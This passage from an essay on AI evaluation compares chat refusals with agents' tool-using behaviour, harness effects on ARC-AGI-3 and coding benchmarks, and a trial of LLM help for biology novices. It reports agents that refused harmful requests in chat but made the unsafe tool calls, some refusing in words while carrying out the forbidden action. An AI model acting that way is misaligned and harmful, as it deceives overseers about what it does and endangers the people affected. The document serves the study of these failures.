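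A low rate of unsafe calls can also mislead. Command R called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Its low rate of unsafe calls therefore reflects reluctance to use tools at least as much as good judgement, and a harness that made it use tools more often might produce more unsafe calls.

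The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tools, because the prompts for the versions with tools also named particular tools to use, while the chat prompts didn't. Some of the gap may therefore come from the wording. False alarms are a smaller concern, since the rules flagged at most 3.4% of harmless runs.

The wording of the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request) affects how often an agent makes unsafe calls. With a neutral prompt, Gemma made them on 25% of the requests it had refused in chat, compared with 3% when the prompt included explicit safety reminders. The same reminders reduced Qwen's rate only from 63% to 39%. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found similar sensitivity in six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing the system prompt moved the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points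 for the steadiest model and 57 for the most sensitive. All six sometimes refused in words while making the forbidden call, even with safety reminders in the prompt. A claim that an agent is safe therefore has to specify its system prompt.

The gap isn't always so large. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compared models that handle both images and text, with and without tools. With tools, every model failed to refuse more often on every dataset in its main experiments, by an average of 5.7 points. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest failure rate without tools, at 13.6%, which rose to 18.1% with them.

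Training in one condition can also help in the other. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports on models trained to refuse in text, with no tool calls in the training data. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the models also made fewer harmful tool calls while still handling the harmless requests in the test. The same recipe didn't work cleanly on every model, and each result comes from a single run. Gupta and colleagues found a possible reason why transfer is partial. In four of their five models, an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it to its chat level prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

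For now, a developer who wants to claim that an agent refuses harmful requests has to test the agent's actions, because a chat test supports only the claim that it refuses the tested requests in chat.

### The harness and the two ARC-AGI-3 scores

A change of harness can alter a score by more than a new generation of model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, scores players on how few actions they need compared with people. In September 2026 it published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on the same day. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and compresses the history when it grows long, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra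 on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ in reasoning effort as well as harness. The harness accounts for 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Effort seems to matter a great deal in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter, where even the lowest score is near the ceiling.

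The figures support two separate claims:

- "Through a minimal interface that is the same for every provider, and with only the notes it chooses to keep, GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on these games at maximum effort."
- "With the context-management features OpenAI built for it, GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on these games at high effort."

The first is suitable for comparison with other companies' models in the Standard harness. The second is more useful to a customer who will run the model with those features on. Neither supports the unqualified claim that "GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3", though OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, then compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored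 in the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

OpenAI had objected to the generic harness before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and the history compressed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI says it trains and deploys its models with these settings. If so, the generic harness was out-of-distribution for Sol's post-training, and the low score may partly reflect unfamiliar conditions.

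ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness allows fair comparison because it gives every model the same interface, and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different claims. However, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, any standard harness contains design choices that suit some models better than others.

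Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard harness. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. The 9.5-point gain from changing the harness is nearly twice the 4.9-point spread among the models. But the six models were similarly capable, and a more varied set would have had a wider spread.

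Other results suggest the effect varies a lot. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long workflows across languages, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92.3% of tasks in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. GLM-5.1's scores in the two harnesses differed by less than a percentage point. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on AI research tasks in three harness settings. No model's best-of-three score changed by more than 0.035 between settings, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the models ranked in the same order in all three. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well harnesses agree in ranking the same models, where 1 is perfect agreement. Its estimates ranged from 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, though both estimates have wide uncertainty intervals.

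The choice of harness depends on the claim. Someone who makes a claim about a model should test it in several harnesses and report how much the conclusions change between them. The harnesses are a sample, just as task families are, so adding more tasks can't make up for using only one harness. Someone who makes a claim about a finished product can test it in just the harness it uses.

### People using a model

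Claims about what people can do with a model's help add another difference between test and use, because the result now depends on what people ask and what they do with the answers. Biologists and governments worry that language models could help novices acquire dangerous skills, and models had already done better than experts on written biology tests. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether models help novices in the laboratory between June and August 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

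The participants worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that represent the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The people judging the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

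These figures leave open whether the models helped. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the success rate to a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few successes the trial had little power to detect a difference. There were signs of a modest benefit. In the group with models, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group (p = 0.059). At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

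The result supports the claim that access to mid-2025 models did not produce a large increase in the tasks novices completed in eight weeks. The main evidence for this is the pooled analysis. For the three core tasks together, even this claim is uncertain because the interval is wide.

Question-answering scores can't replace such a trial because they measure another quantity. A benchmark estimates how often the model answers correctly. The trial estimates

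P(person succeeds | model and internet) − P(person succeeds | internet only),

and a benchmark has no second group. Even a perfect model would add little if people could find the same information online, or if their difficulty lay in handling the equipment. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words.

The questions also differ. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. In the cloning task, the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Four in ten of them never uploaded an image to a model. Participants who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells,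 so low use alone probably doesn't explain the result.

The trial also doesn't measure how much later models help. The set of models changed while it ran. GPT-5 became available on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make far fewer errors in sequence analysis, which was one of the weak points in the trial. People are also getting more practised at using models. These changes could increase the benefit, but a lack of hands-on skill might still limit novices, and a single trial can't establish a trend from which to predict the outcome. Hong and colleagues say their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from leading models.

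### When a realistic trial takes too long

Developers can object that trials in real conditions are too slow to be useful. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, when the newest model in the trial was already six months old. A more conclusive trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. By the time it finished, most users would have switched to other models.

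The developer can narrow the claim instead. People who evaluate automated driving already do this by stating an operational design domain, meaning the roads, places, weather and traffic in which a vehicle is supposed to work. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats those conditions as part of the claim. It proposes that before comparing two systems, evaluators write down what has to match: the ability, the outcome measured, the opportunities to fail, the conditions of use and the point of comparison.

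A biology benchmark score supports the claim that a model answers 70% of the benchmark's expert-written questions correctly, and a developer can check that within days. A claim that names the model, the users and the date stays true after new models come out, but it applies to less and less of what people use.

The drawback of narrowing the claim is that a government deciding whether to worry about novices needs the broader one. It may have to act before a trial is finished, relying on benchmark results and an assumption about how far they carry over to people. A narrow claim at least makes that assumption visible, so the government can decide how much caution the assumption requires.

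Many changes of condition are also much easier to test than the effect on people. The Sudoku developer can spend an afternoon running the same 1,000 grids in three layouts, in a second harness and in the middle of a chat. Barzdukas and colleagues' models would have failed the first few questions asked with the other prefix.
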